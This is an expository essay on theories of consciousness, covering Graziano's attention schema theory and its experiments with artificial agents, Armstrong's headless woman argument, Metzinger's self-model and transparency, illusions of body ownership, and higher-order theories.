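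Graziano has a good explanation of why the impression survives once people have learned about neurons. He describes a girl who pretends to be a puppy. She knows that she isn't one, because her body schema, her eyesight and her memories all represent her as a girl. If someone could rewrite all of these to represent a puppy, she would believe that she was one. If she was clever, she might accept the argument that she can't be a puppy because puppies can't speak English, but she would still feel like one. Automatic models don't change when beliefs do, so someone who comes to accept that experience is a brain process still has the same attention schema.

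The theory explains much less about the particular way that red looks. Attending to red and attending to green would presumably involve the same kind of grasp, so the attention schema, unlike the gensym program, can't explain why nobody can describe how the two colours differ. The schema does add the idea of *having* an experience, which the program lacked.

### Caricatures and other self-models

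Graziano's theory is close to illusionism, but he has long disliked the word "illusion". In 2016 he gave three reasons. People usually think that an illusion is of something that doesn't exist, but attention exists. They also think that an illusion is a mistake, but a model that omits useless detail is working as it should. And they assume that somebody must be experiencing the illusion, which presupposes the experience that the theory was meant to explain. He prefers "caricature", since a caricature distorts a real person but can still be recognisable and useful.

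By 2024 Graziano was using "illusionism" as a name for the whole family of such theories, but he still thought "caricature" was the better word for consciousness. He compares consciousness to a photograph of a house that has been photocopied too many times. An investigator who has only the smudged copy should look for a real house, but not one that is flat, blurred and three inches tall. Graziano thinks the extreme view, that nothing real lies behind the copy, is unlikely, because evolution would hardly have given almost everyone an elaborate model of something that isn't there.

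Graziano also thinks that other theories of consciousness need a self-model. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in the 1980s, holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a system that broadcasts it widely around the brain. Graziano objects that broadcasting information about an apple lets Bob say that there is an apple, but not that he is experiencing it. He therefore adds a model of the workspace. A crude model of a central place that things pass through before they affect speech and action could easily lead Bob to describe an inner theatre. Information from this model would also have to enter the workspace to affect what Bob says, so the workspace would contain information about the apple and about how the workspace handles it.

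Graziano adds a self-model to integrated information theory in the same way. In his version, neurons would detect how integrated the brain's activity is and build a simple model of it, and people would describe what the model represents as experience. Integration without such a model would be unrelated to consciousness. This avoids the implication that very simple physical systems are slightly conscious, but he expects the theory's supporters to reject the change. He also admits it isn't clear whether neurons could detect integration, or why a brain would benefit from knowing about it.

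Graziano finally suggests that these may all be versions of one theory. Attention strengthens signals, strong signals reach the workspace, and the colours and shapes of attended objects become integrated, so all three could be aspects of the same selective processing. That would make it less surprising that theorists who start from introspection propose such different theories. But it would also make his theory harder to test, because evidence linking experience with any of the three would seem to support it.

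The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have designed an abstract machine with a similar combination of parts, called the Conscious Turing Machine after Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) gives the machine more than ten million processors, each of which submits a small chunk of information at every tick of a clock, about ten times a second. The chunks compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament with at least 24 rounds. Each match is partly random, so a chunk with a score of 6 beats a chunk with a score of 2 with probability 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. The winner occupies a "stage" that holds only one chunk, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors.

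The Blums define "conscious awareness" as the processors' reception of this broadcast, and say that neuroscientists would roughly call it attention. What they call the feeling of consciousness also depends on special processors, including one that models the world and another that produces inner speech. Since a model of the world can include the machine, the machine could come to represent itself as aware of what is on its stage. The Blums don't claim their definitions prove that the machine feels anything.

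### Attention to cues that people don't see

If awareness is the brain's model of attention, people should find it harder to control their attention to things they aren't aware of. *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (Webb, Kean and Graziano, 2016) tested this prediction in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 75 people looked at the centre of a screen while a white spot flashed for about 50 milliseconds on the left or right. White rings then appeared on both sides. A ring that immediately follows a spot usually stops people from seeing the spot, but a 50-millisecond gap between the two lets them see it. People reported a spot on 80% of trials with the gap, on 30% without it, and on 11% when there had been no spot. A tilted line then appeared on one of the rings, and people had to say which way it leaned.

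Reaction times show how much attention the spot attracted, because people respond faster when the line appears where they are already attending. For example, if someone takes 660 milliseconds when the line is on the same side as the spot and 690 when it is on the other side, the spot's effect is 30 milliseconds. Webb and colleagues measured this effect at five delays after the spot, from 165 to 590 milliseconds.

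Hidden spots attracted about as much attention as visible ones, averaged over the delays. The effect of visible spots stayed fairly constant across delays, while the effect of hidden spots varied a lot and was larger than that of visible spots at 270 milliseconds.

The second experiment, with 75 new people, was the same except that nobody was asked about seeing the spot, which made it irrelevant to the task. People normally avoid a place for a moment after something irrelevant has drawn their attention there. This happened with visible spots, whose effect fell below zero at 485 milliseconds, but the effect of hidden spots only faded to zero. In the third experiment, 26 people looked for a faint dot, and the researchers used only the trials in which people were sure whether they had seen it. Dots with more contrast attracted more attention, and this difference was greater when people hadn't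 seen them.

Graziano's theory predicts all three results, but the statistical evidence is not very strong. The key comparisons had p-values of 0.02 or 0.03, so chance alone would produce differences at least that large two or three times in a hundred. Each person in the first experiment was tested at only one delay, so the researchers inferred the unsteadiness from differences between groups of 15 people and did not observe it in any one person's attention. The same groups responded alike to visible spots, which makes it less likely that the unsteadiness only reflected differences between the people in them.

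Another, more ordinary explanation of the results is that people who see a cue can decide how much attention to give it. Webb and colleagues doubt this, because people don't decide to avoid a place that has just distracted them. They also argue that people had too little time to decide in the third experiment, where the target appeared only 50 milliseconds after the dot. That argument is weaker, since the target stayed on the screen for a second and people's attention could have shifted while they looked for it. Graziano's laboratory later ran a better test, in which a cue predicted where a target would appear but nobody told the participants. Their attention came to follow the prediction without their noticing, but only when they could see the cue.

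Earlier work by P. A. McCormick also supports this. *Follow the sign! Top-down contingent attentional capture of masked arrow cues* describes the experiment, in which a bar appeared on one side and the target appeared on the opposite side in 85% of trials. People who saw the bar moved their attention away from it as instructed. When they didn't see it, their attention stayed with the bar. But *A Cue from the Unconscious* points out that participants first had to overcome the bar's pull on their attention, and awareness may be necessary only for that. It used symbols that have no such pull, and reports that people anticipated locations even when a mask hid the symbols. This is consistent with Graziano's prediction that control is poorer without awareness but not lost entirely, though it shows that unseen cues can guide attention more flexibly than McCormick's results suggested.

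None of these experiments distinguishes attention schema theory from global workspace theory. If a visible cue is one that the workspace has broadcast, the systems that control attention have better information about it and might work better for that reason alone. A decisive experiment would have to disrupt a person's model of attention while leaving their information about the cue intact. Nobody has yet found a way to do this in people.

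### Modelling other people's attention

Graziano thinks the attention schema first evolved to control one's own attention and later became useful for predicting other people's behavior. If Bill is attending to a sandwich, the sandwich will probably affect what Bill does next. On this view, people attribute awareness to Bill by applying to him the same sort of model they apply to themselves. They can't help applying it to ventriloquists' dummies too, even though they know dummies aren't aware.

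Some experiments suggest that the model of other people's attention is also a caricature. Arvid Guterstam, Graziano and colleagues showed people a picture of a face looking from one side at a paper tube standing on a table, and asked how far the tube could tilt before it fell. People's answers were slightly biased, as if the gaze were pushing the tube away from the face. The bias disappeared when the face wore a blindfold. Hardly any of the participants said they believed that anything comes out of people's eyes. In 2020 Guterstam and colleagues also reported that the brain responds to a face looking at an object partly as it responds to movement.

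These results are good evidence that people have a simplified and literally false model of gaze that doesn't depend on their beliefs. *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) considers how an implicit theory of other minds may have shaped people's understanding of consciousness. But the gaze results don't fit the account of the bodiless grasp especially well. A beam that can push a paper tube has a direction and a force, so it is more like an ordinary physical thing than the experience people find in themselves. If people use the same model for themselves and others, it is puzzling that only the version for others includes a force.

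Researchers have also looked for the attention schema in the brain, mostly around the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Damage there can cause neglect, in which a patient stops being aware of one side of the world. Graziano reports that parts of the same area are active when people judge what others are aware of. In *Cortical Networks Involved in Visual Awareness Independently of Visual Attention*, Webb, Igelstrom and colleagues (2016) scanned people viewing stimuli that attracted similar amounts of attention whether or not people were aware of them. They linked awareness to activity in networks that overlap the temporoparietal junction, but found no significant awareness-related activity in the banks of the intraparietal sulcus, a fold further up that neuroscientists traditionally associate with controlling attention.

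Jorge Morales and colleagues objected that the scanning study hadn't fully equalised attention. Graziano replied in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018) that researchers can make the levels roughly equal, and that any remaining difference probably doesn't explain the results. But the objection has some force, because his own team had found that attention to seen and unseen cues varies differently over time, so levels that match at one moment may not match a tenth of a second later. Even if the networks contribute to awareness, it doesn't follow that they do so by modelling attention. The temporoparietal junction seems to have several functions, as Graziano accepts.

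### Artificial agents that track their own attention

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested the claim about control directly by building an artificial agent and removing its model of attention. The agent plays a game on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. A ball falls from the top to the bottom in ten steps, changing direction as it falls, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle. Random noise covers the grid except for a movable window of 3 by 3 squares, which serves as the agent's attention. Outside the window, each square has a 50% chance of turning black at every step. The agent gains half a point for each step on which the window contains the ball and loses half a point otherwise. It gains two more points for catching the ball and loses two for missing it.

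The agent's attention schema is a second grid, which shows where the window is and nothing about the ball. Five copies of the agent each practised for 150,000 games. With the schema, they scored about 3.5 out of 5 for following the ball by the end. Agents trained without it scored only about 0.4. This is a little surprising, because they could in principle have found the window by looking for the clear patch in the noise.

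Wilterson and Graziano gave their agent a ready-made schema, so Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop one by itself. Their version of the game added a second grid with a black square that the agent could move freely and that had no built-in link to the window. The maximum scores were 4 for following the ball and 2 for catching it.

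| What the agent had | Following the ball | Catching the ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A square that it learned to move | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| A square that always copied the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| A square that it had learned to move, but which then moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| No square during training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its window, though the square did not copy the window exactly. Piefke and colleagues trained another network to work out the window's position. It was right 60% of the time from the game grid alone and 81% of the time when it also had the square. An exact copy of the window was no more useful than the square.

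The square was useful only when the window was hard to find. With no noise the agent can see the ball anywhere, and with maximum noise the whole grid is black except for the window. In both cases, making the square move at random did little harm. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent for each level of noise, and suggest that a larger network or one with a memory might manage without the square. But an agent that worked out where its window was by adding up its past moves would have a crude attention schema. The disagreement over whether control requires a schema therefore depends partly on what counts as one.

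Engineers sometimes support the idea with a theorem from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem uses "model" very loosely, to mean only that the regulator's responses correspond to the system's states. A thermostat that switches on when a room is cold and off when it is warm comes close to being a model in this sense. Being such a model requires far less than representing what attention is.

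Some recent models control attention without any explicit model of it. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026) describes an artificial visual system in which connections from later stages back to earlier ones control the flow of information. After training on recognising and separating objects, it could orient to a location, filter out distractions and search a scene. It also missed unexpected objects under some of the same conditions as people. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, announced in *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025) that effects typical of attention emerge in an image-processing network with no special attention component, though this simple form of attention may not account for all of human attention. Both models weaken the argument that brains need an attention schema to control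 attention, though neither shows that brains lack one.

Other studies involve several interacting agents. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) predicts that an agent with a model of its own attention can use it to infer what other agents are attending to, and so coordinate with them better. According to Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, experiments have consistently confirmed this, and agents with such a model also become easier for others to predict. The evidence is weaker than their summary suggests, because two of the four studies they cite for better cooperation are the catching games, which have only one agent.

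All these agents leave the main claim about reports untested. The second grid contains only the window's location. If the catching agent could talk, it might say that its window was in the fourth column, but it would have no reason to say that it had a vivid, non-physical grasp of the ball. For that, it would need a general description of attention as something that takes hold of things and makes them available. Wilterson and Graziano didn't build this in, though they say that the network might learn some of it implicitly. It's also unclear how much such a description would help with control, since the agent did well with just the location.

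It's also unclear whether Graziano's theory implies that the agents are conscious. A writer on the forum LessWrong objected, in *link attention schema theory of consciousness*, that the theory makes every controller with an internal model conscious, including industrial machinery and probably the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. That isn't quite right, because Graziano's theory concerns models of attention, and a factory controller models something else. But the catching agent does model its own attention. Graziano says that it makes no sense to ask which part of a system contains the consciousness, and that his theory explains why people claim to be conscious, which the agent doesn't do. But in 2016 he wrote that a rat could have the relevant model without being able to talk, and he summed up his theory by saying that awareness *is* an attention schema.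 By that standard, it's hard to see why the rat would be aware and the agent wouldn't.

Normandale and colleagues propose a test for large language models that comes closer to the main claim. Researchers would search a model's internal activity for a variable that represents the model's own attention, change it, and see whether the model's priorities and its reports about itself both shift as predicted. If they did, the reports would depend on a self-model rather than merely imitate what people write. Normandale and colleagues call this a test for consciousness, although they accept that modelling one's own attention may not be enough for phenomenal consciousness. The same experiment could help to distinguish Graziano's theory from global workspace theory in its original form if researchers changed only the system's model of its attention and left its information about the attended object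 alone. Graziano would expect the system to control its attention less well and to describe its awareness differently, whereas a workspace theorist would have no particular reason to expect either.

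## Self-models that are not recognised as models

Graziano's theory explains why people's idea of their own attention leaves out neurons, but an idea can leave out neurons without representing attention as non-neural. He replies to Kammerer that physical properties seem not to apply to experience, but this does not explain why they seem not to apply.

### From a covered head to no head

The best-known attempt to answer this question is Armstrong's comparison with the headless woman illusion, in which a black cloth makes a woman appear to have no head. He used it in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968) to defend the view that the mind is physical. Opponents had pointed out that mental processes don't appear to be brain processes, and that sounds don't appear to be vibrations in the air. Armstrong accepted this, but argued that things would appear this way even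 if materialism were true, so the appearance is no evidence against it.

The audience in effect moves from the first of these thoughts to the second:

1. I do not see that she has a head.
2. I see that she has no head.

This inference is invalid. In the first sentence "not" applies to the seeing, and in the second "no" applies to the head. Someone with their eyes shut could truthfully say the first but not the second. In the same way, "I am not aware that my experience is a brain process" doesn't imply "I am aware that my experience is not a brain process". But Armstrong needed to show only that people tend to make this inference.

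People don't usually mistake failing to see something for seeing that it is absent. If a tall hat blocks someone's view of an actor's head, the actor doesn't look headless, because the hat is visibly in the way. But when a magician covers a performer's head with a cloth that the audience can't tell from the backdrop, the performer looks headless. Introspection is more like the magician's trick. A person attending to the red of a tomato finds no edge or blur where the brain's processing drops out of view. The illusion therefore seems to need both missing information and the absence of any sign that it is missing.

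These two conditions together don't seem to be enough. A person also can't observe how their brain produces the belief that Rome is in Italy, and has no sign that anything is hidden, yet most people find it much less puzzling that a brain could hold a belief than that it could produce the look of red. The gensym program suggests one reason. A belief has parts that a person can describe, such as Rome, Italy and a relation between them, whereas red has none.

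One can accept Armstrong's account without denying that experience exists. *Headlessness without Illusions* (2020) combines a version of the account with a theory of the special concepts people have of their experiences, and argues that the combination explains why materialism seems false while leaving experience real.

### The phenomenal self-model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has worked since the early 1990s on models that a brain uses without any sign that they are models. *Précis* (Metzinger, 2005) summarises the theory of his book *Being No One*. Its central notion is the phenomenal self-model, the conscious part of the brain's representation of the whole organism. It includes a person's current bodily sensations, their emotions and the thoughts they experience as their own.

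Phantom limbs show that such a representation can differ from the body. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, describes a patient called Philip, who had lost his left arm and for years had felt a paralysed arm in its place. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran used an upright mirror in a box to make the reflection of Philip's right hand appear where his left hand would have been. When Philip tried to move both hands together, he felt his missing elbow and wrist move. When he closed his eyes, the phantom froze again. Since there was no arm to move, only the representation can have changed. Another patient, born without forearms or legs, had felt them for as long as she could remember, so people can have phantoms of limbs they never had.

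A self-model doesn't have to be conscious. In 2006 Josh Bongard and colleagues built a four-legged robot that works out the shape of its own body. It makes a random movement and generates 15 candidate models of itself that could explain its sensor readings. It then picks the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, and uses the result to improve them. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and learned to limp. Metzinger uses the robot to show that a system can have a self-model without being aware of it, so a theory of the sense of being someone has to say what else is needed. He thinks the main requirement is transparency, meaning that the system does not recognise its self-model as a model.

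### Transparency

A representation is transparent, in Metzinger's sense, when the system using it cannot recognise it as a representation. It goes unnoticed, like a clean window pane when someone looks through it at the garden. Its workings are therefore hidden, and Metzinger calls transparency "a special form of darkness". This differs from the everyday sense, in which an organisation is transparent when outsiders can see how it works. Nor does transparency mean that people can't be wrong about their own minds.

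His working definition is that a representation is transparent to the extent that attention can't reach the earlier stages of the processing that produced it. Someone looking at a tomato can attend to its colour or its outline, but not to the stage at which the signals from the two eyes still conflicted. Timing is another example. Ernst Pöppel proposed that the brain treats signals that arrive within a short window as simultaneous and doesn't record their order. If so, no later process can attend to that order.

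Other philosophers use "transparency" for the claim, associated with Fred Dretske among others, that introspection reveals only what an experience represents, such as the tomato's redness, and nothing about the state that represents it. In *Dretske on transparency*, Metzinger (2018) rejects Dretske's model of introspective self-knowledge but thinks much of its framework is still useful. Metzinger's own notion of transparency allows for degrees. Seeing is nearly always transparent. Deliberate thinking is mostly opaque, meaning that people recognise their thoughts as thoughts that could be wrong. Emotions can shift between the two. A woman who trusts a friend simply finds him trustworthy, but if he betrays her, she realises that her trust was a mistaken representation of him.

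Metzinger gives several reasons why brains might work this way. Attending to every stage of processing would take time and neural resources, and an animal absorbed in its own processing could lose touch with its surroundings. He also thinks that transparency prevents an endless series of self-models within self-models, because the brain treats one model as simply *me*.

The regress argument is weaker than the others. Any model with limited detail ends the regress, whether or not the system recognises it as a model. A phone's battery estimate doesn't include an estimate of the estimate, and this doesn't require the phone to treat the estimate as the battery itself. So avoiding a regress would explain why self-models are incomplete, but not why people take them to be the real thing.

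Transparency explains why introspection gives no sign that anything is hidden, which Armstrong's comparison left unexplained. It also explains why red seems to be on the tomato rather than in a state of the viewer. It is less helpful in explaining why experience seems not to be neural. If states seemed non-neural because we don't notice that they are representations, opaque states should seem more like brain activity. But people who recognise their thoughts as thoughts don't experience them as brain activity either.

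### Whether selves exist

Metzinger concludes that "No such things as selves exist in the world". Organisms exist, and some have self-models. What people call the self is the content of such a model. The model represents an independent, indivisible thing with an unchanging core. Because people can't recognise the model as a model, they take themselves to be that thing.

The existence of a self-model doesn't by itself show that there are no selves, since the body schema is also a model and arms exist. That conclusion also requires that nothing fits what the self-model represents. One could reply that the self is just the living person, whom the model describes badly, as Graziano thinks the attention schema describes attention badly. Someone who uses "self" this way can accept most of Metzinger's psychology and still say that selves exist.

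In 1998 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker presented the first-person perspective as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain everything in terms that natural science accepts. Metzinger replies that thinking of oneself as "I" always depends on an existing transparent representation of oneself. But when someone says "I am hungry", they can be right, and a representation can't be hungry. So "I" more plausibly refers to the organism, by means of this self-model, than to the model's content.

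Metzinger adds a model of the relation between the self and whatever it is directed at, with contents such as "I am someone who is looking at this book". This model resembles the attention schema, but it explicitly includes the represented self as part of the relation. A system with such a model could represent its seeing as well as the thing it sees, so it would have at least the information needed to report that it is aware of something.

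### Lucid dreams

If transparency produces the sense of being someone, weakening it should weaken that sense. Metzinger predicts that if the whole self-model became opaque, the sense of self would disappear.

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that they are dreaming and may recognise the street, crowd and sky they see as products of their own mind. Metzinger considers this the best example of an almost completely opaque state, meaning one experienced as a model. But the dreamer still seems to themselves to be a real person having a dream, so the self-model remains transparent. This suggests that a brain can recognise one of its models as a model while failing to recognise another.

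Lucid dreams also expose a problem with the working definition. Dreamers may realise that they are dreaming because a clock shows an impossible time. They have then recognised a representation as a representation without attending to any earlier stage of processing, although the definition implies that the two go together. In *‘Seeing the Dark’*, Limanowski and Friston (2018) try to explain the difference between transparent and opaque states in terms of precision, the brain's estimates of how reliable its own signals are. Such an account might cover the dreamer, whose doubts about the dreamed scene need not depend on access to how the brain produced it.

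### The full-body illusion

In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber hand, and many people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Video ergo sum* (Lenggenhager, Tadi, Metzinger and colleagues, 2007) extended this to the whole body. Participants wore a headset that showed them their own body from behind, as if it were standing two metres in front of them. An experimenter stroked their real back while they watched the strokes land on the body in front, either at the same time or out of step. The experimenters then moved each participant, blindfolded, and asked them to return to where they had been standing.

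When the strokes matched, participants felt as if the body in front were their own, and they returned to a spot closer to it than where they had stood. Scientific American reported that people who saw a mannequin also drifted towards it, and that people who saw a metal block moved slightly towards it, but this shift fell just short of statistical significance. The illusion disappeared if the strokes fell out of rhythm or the participant moved a hand.

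In a later experiment, described in *Keeping in Touch with One's Self* (2009), Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke attached four pairs of small lights and vibrators to people's backs. Participants had to say quickly whether each vibration was high or low on the back while ignoring the lights. They located the vibrations towards the body they saw. Quick responses like these are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire.

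The philosopher Adrian Alsmith objected that only the stroked part of the body might be affected, which would make this a trunk illusion. In the interview *Bodily boundaries and beyond* (Lenggenhager, Ho and Millière, 2020), Lenggenhager agreed that walking back to a spot can't distinguish a displaced trunk from a displaced body. She thought the objection was probably wrong, though, because no participant had reported feeling fragmented and another research group had found that ownership spread to untouched parts of the body.

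A more serious worry is that people feel what they think the experimenter expects. Suggestible people score higher on the rubber-hand illusion, and people's expectations predict their scores. Lenggenhager doubts that this explains everything, since researchers have reported similar effects in animals, but she says some of the most striking results need replication with larger samples. Another objection is that people may just recognise the image as a picture of themselves. Pomés and Slater (2013) set out to address this in *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body*. *Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies* reports that matched strokes made people identify with objects as well as with bodies.

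If the effect is genuine, it shows that the sense of where one is and which body is one's own depends on how the brain combines sight and touch, and that a few minutes of mismatched signals can change it. The effect also resembles Graziano's example of the girl who feels like a puppy, because the feeling persists even though participants know that they are looking at a video. The experiment changes what the self-model represents, but participants still feel like someone throughout and don't come to recognise the self-model as a model, so it doesn't test transparency.

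Out-of-body experiences are a stronger version that occurs naturally, in which people seem to float above their own body and look down at it. Metzinger has suggested that the idea of a soul may have come from sincere reports of these experiences. If so, they would help explain why people think a self could leave its body. They would not explain why red seems unlike neural activity, because that also puzzles people who have never had an out-of-body experience.

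### Depersonalisation and Cotard's syndrome

People with depersonalisation feel detached from their thoughts, actions or body, and may say they feel like a robot or a puppet. According to Metzinger's theory, a thought or a leg feels like one's own when the brain has integrated it into the self-model, and this integration can fail for some things but not others. In support, he cites people with schizophrenia who experience some of their thoughts as not theirs, and patients with brain damage who deny that a leg belongs to them.

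These cases are good evidence that a person can have a thought without feeling that it is their own, but weaker evidence about transparency. A person who feels like a robot may have a damaged self-model, or an intact one that has begun to seem like a construction, and it isn't clear from the theory how to tell which. Most people with depersonalisation also say that it is *as if* they were a robot, and they find this distressing, which suggests that they still experience themselves as someone to whom it is happening.

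Philosophers disagree about whether any state in depersonalisation lacks a self completely. Letheby's *Being for no-one* discusses such states as possible counterexamples to the principle that all experience involves minimal self-awareness. Alexandre Billon and Uriah Kriegel defend the principle by arguing that a state without any self-awareness wouldn't be a conscious experience. This defence makes the principle very hard to test, because it classifies any apparent counterexample as unconscious.

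Patients with Cotard's syndrome say that they do not exist, are dead or have lost their organs. In 1880 the French neurologist Jules Cotard, after whom the syndrome is named, described a woman who said she had no brain, nerves or stomach. A person can therefore sincerely reject what most people consider the most certain thing they know, even though denying one's own existence seems self-contradictory, since somebody has to exist to do it. This means that people can use the word "I" without being certain that they exist.

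Their denial doesn't show that these patients have no self-model. They walk, answer questions and refer to themselves, which would be difficult without one. On Metzinger's theory, they may have a transparent self-model with very abnormal content, so that being dead seems to them a plain fact and not a way of representing themselves. Another possibility is that the model is only slightly abnormal and the patient explains it badly. Someone who no longer feels any emotional response might conclude that they have died, much as the split-brain patient came up with a reason for choosing the shovel. A verbal denial can't settle which explanation is right.

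### Awareness without a sense of self

Since 2020 Metzinger has studied what he calls minimal phenomenal experience, the simplest possible kind of consciousness. His main evidence comes from meditators who describe being awake and aware without thoughts, a sense of time or a sense of being a self. His book *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) draws on more than 500 such reports. According to a *Book review* (2026), he takes pure consciousness to be what people experience when they attend to awareness itself, the medium they normally look through without noticing.

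In 2005, Metzinger described reports of experiences without a sense of self as containing a performative self-contradiction, because people remember the experience as something that happened to them while saying that nobody was there. One possible answer is that the brain stores a record of the state and attaches it to the person's life story only afterwards. But a person who remembers no sense of self may also have had one and forgotten it, or not attended to it. Meditators have also often read about what they are supposed to find, which may influence their reports.

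Several critics discussed this work in a 2026 issue of a German journal of theology and philosophy. *Editorial* (Lang and Viertbauer, 2026) introduces the issue.

- Lang, Schramke and Knoll (2026), in *Meditation and Self-Awareness*, side with Metzinger against the thesis that all consciousness includes awareness of an "I". They accept evidence from meditation only if the practice is secular and has no particular goal, and they distinguish it from trance, suggestion and hallucination.
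- Gauvry (2026), in *Current Challenges in Modeling Minimal Phenomenal Experiences (MPE)*, considers people whose surgeons have disconnected one half of the brain from the rest to treat epilepsy. The isolated half may or may not be conscious, and Gauvry argues that such cases call into question whether the model applies to all consciousness, mainly because it is so hard to know what is going on in them.
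- Schöllhorn-Gaar (2026), in *Pure Consciousness and Bewusstseinskultur*, questions how experiences without positive perceptual content could be the foundation of a new culture, as Metzinger hopes.

Metzinger (2026), in *Replik*, answers his critics by trying to clarify the concept of minimal phenomenal experience. Gauvry's objection looks the hardest to meet by clarification alone. The concept is drawn from what meditators report afterwards, and an isolated hemisphere can't report its states, so the concept gives little help in deciding whether such a hemisphere has minimal phenomenal experience. The worry about meditators' expectations is easier to address, since researchers could compare reports from people who had and hadn't read about pure consciousness.

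If the meditators are right, awareness doesn't require a model of oneself as a person. This is less of a problem for Metzinger than it sounds, because even in 2005 he defined the simplest consciousness as the presence of a world, with no self in it, and used the self-model to explain why ordinary experience seems to belong to someone. It is a bigger problem for anyone who says that being aware consists in having a model of oneself as a subject.

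Awareness could still be connected with self-modelling. In 2020 Metzinger suggested that pure awareness could be the content of the brain's model of its own alertness. Such a model counts as a self-model in the broad sense, because the system represents and uses one of its own states, even though the model doesn't represent a self. The attention schema might likewise survive the loss of a sense of being someone. So the reports, if accurate, count against self-model theories that require a representation of a self, but are compatible with those that require only a representation of the system's own states. Losoncz, in *A Critical Dialogue with Metzinger’s Philosophy of Pure Consciousness*, describes these states as having no specific object and no particular qualities, which will make it difficult to show which model, if any, they depend on.

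### Whether transparency presupposes experience

The main objection to the theory is that only someone able to notice a model can fail to notice it. If transparency means that a person doesn't experience a representation as a representation, the explanation already assumes that the person has experiences. Metzinger invites this objection when he says that people are systems that "constantly confuse themselves" with the content of their self-model, because being confused seems to require a subject. However, he offers the remark only as a manner of speaking.

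Transparency can be defined without a subject, as missing information. The system's attention can't reach the earlier stages of processing, so the system can't represent the model as a model. But on this definition transparency is extremely common. The limping robot can't represent its self-model as a model, and neither can a phone with a battery estimate, yet presumably neither feels like anyone. Metzinger avoids this result by stipulating that unconscious representations are neither transparent nor opaque. This makes the account circular again, because a representation now has to be conscious before it can be transparent.

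Metzinger raised the charge of circularity himself. He answers that explaining how ordinary experience comes to belong to a self requires a part of the self-model that stays transparent, but that transparency may not be necessary for experience in general if selfless states also count as experiences. His claim about selves is also conditional. If a system meets all the other conditions for having experiences, adding a transparent self-model will give it the experience of being someone.

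This answer works against the charge of circularity, but it means that something other than transparency has to explain why there is experience at all. Metzinger's other two conditions for minimal consciousness are that information is available throughout the system and that the system represents it as happening now. Engineers could presumably build a robot that met both conditions and had a self-model it couldn't inspect. The robot might well insist that it was someone, and the theory would explain why, but it gives no further reason to think that the robot would have experiences.

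## Awareness of awareness: higher-order states and recursive self-observation

Higher-order theorists suggest that a robot with a self-model it can't inspect might still lack awareness of its own mental states. They think that seeing a tomato becomes conscious when the person is aware of seeing it. If they are right, every experience involves some awareness of awareness, even when a cook is too busy slicing the tomato to think about seeing it.

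*Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* (2025) identifies the idea that higher-order theories share as the transitivity principle, which holds that a mental state is conscious only when a higher-order state, meaning another mental state of the same person, represents it. In a standard example, a driver lost in thought stops at a red light and a minute later doesn't remember stopping. Her visual system registered the light, but higher-order theorists would say that she didn't consciously see it, because she had no higher-order state representing her seeing it.

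### The regress

The transitivity principle leads to trouble when combined with two other plausible claims:

1. A state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it.
2. A person is aware of being in a state only if a second state represents the first.
3. A state can make someone aware of something only if it is itself conscious.

Suppose that every conscious state must be represented by another state, and that this other state must also be conscious. Then someone who consciously sees a tomato needs a state that represents the seeing, another that represents that state, and so on without end. Ryle's diarist can never record his latest entry, but the entries he has already written don't depend on his doing so. Here, the whole endless series would have to exist before anyone could consciously see a tomato. Since nobody has infinitely many mental states, at least one of these claims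 must be false.

David Rosenthal, who has defended a higher-order theory since 1986, rejects the third claim. In his theory, the cook consciously sees the tomato because she also has a thought, roughly that she is seeing a tomato. She normally isn't aware of this thought. When somebody asks what she can see and she attends to her own seeing, she forms a second thought about the first, which makes the first conscious. This is how Rosenthal explains introspection. The second thought is unconscious, so no further thought has to represent it and the series stops.

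In Rosenthal's theory, an unconscious thought can make another mental state conscious, much as many people can make a singer famous by knowing about her without being famous themselves. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reports the obvious objection, which asks how an unconscious thought could make anything else conscious. This objection assumes that a thought must itself be conscious to make another state conscious.

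Alvin Goldman raised a harder problem. Thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious, so why should thinking about a visual state make it conscious? Rosenthal can reply that the thought doesn't change the visual state. It makes the person seem to themselves to be seeing a tomato, and he thinks that is all it takes for the seeing to be conscious. People who think there is more to an experience than how a person's mental life appears to them will not accept this.

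### A higher-order thought with nothing below it

Thoughts about one's own mental states can be wrong. Suppose a scientist stimulated someone's brain so that they had the thought that they were seeing red, but no visual state of seeing red. Rosenthal says this would be just like seeing red, because the person's mental life would appear the same to them.

Ned Block argued in 2011 that this answer undermines the theory. The transitivity principle explains an experience of red as a state of seeing red that has become conscious. In Block's case, someone has an experience of red but no such state. The thought can't be the conscious state either, because nothing represents it, so the person has an experience without being in any conscious state.

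A higher-order theorist could insist that the visual state must exist. The person in the experiment would then have no experience of red, despite being sure they were seeing red and finding nothing wrong when they reflected on it. This is an odd result for a theory that explains experience by people's awareness of their own states. Richard Brown suggests instead that the experience belongs to the higher-order state itself, whether or not anything represents that state. This removes the contradiction but gives up the transitivity principle. It also leaves open why representing one's seeing should feel like something if representing a tomato doesn't.

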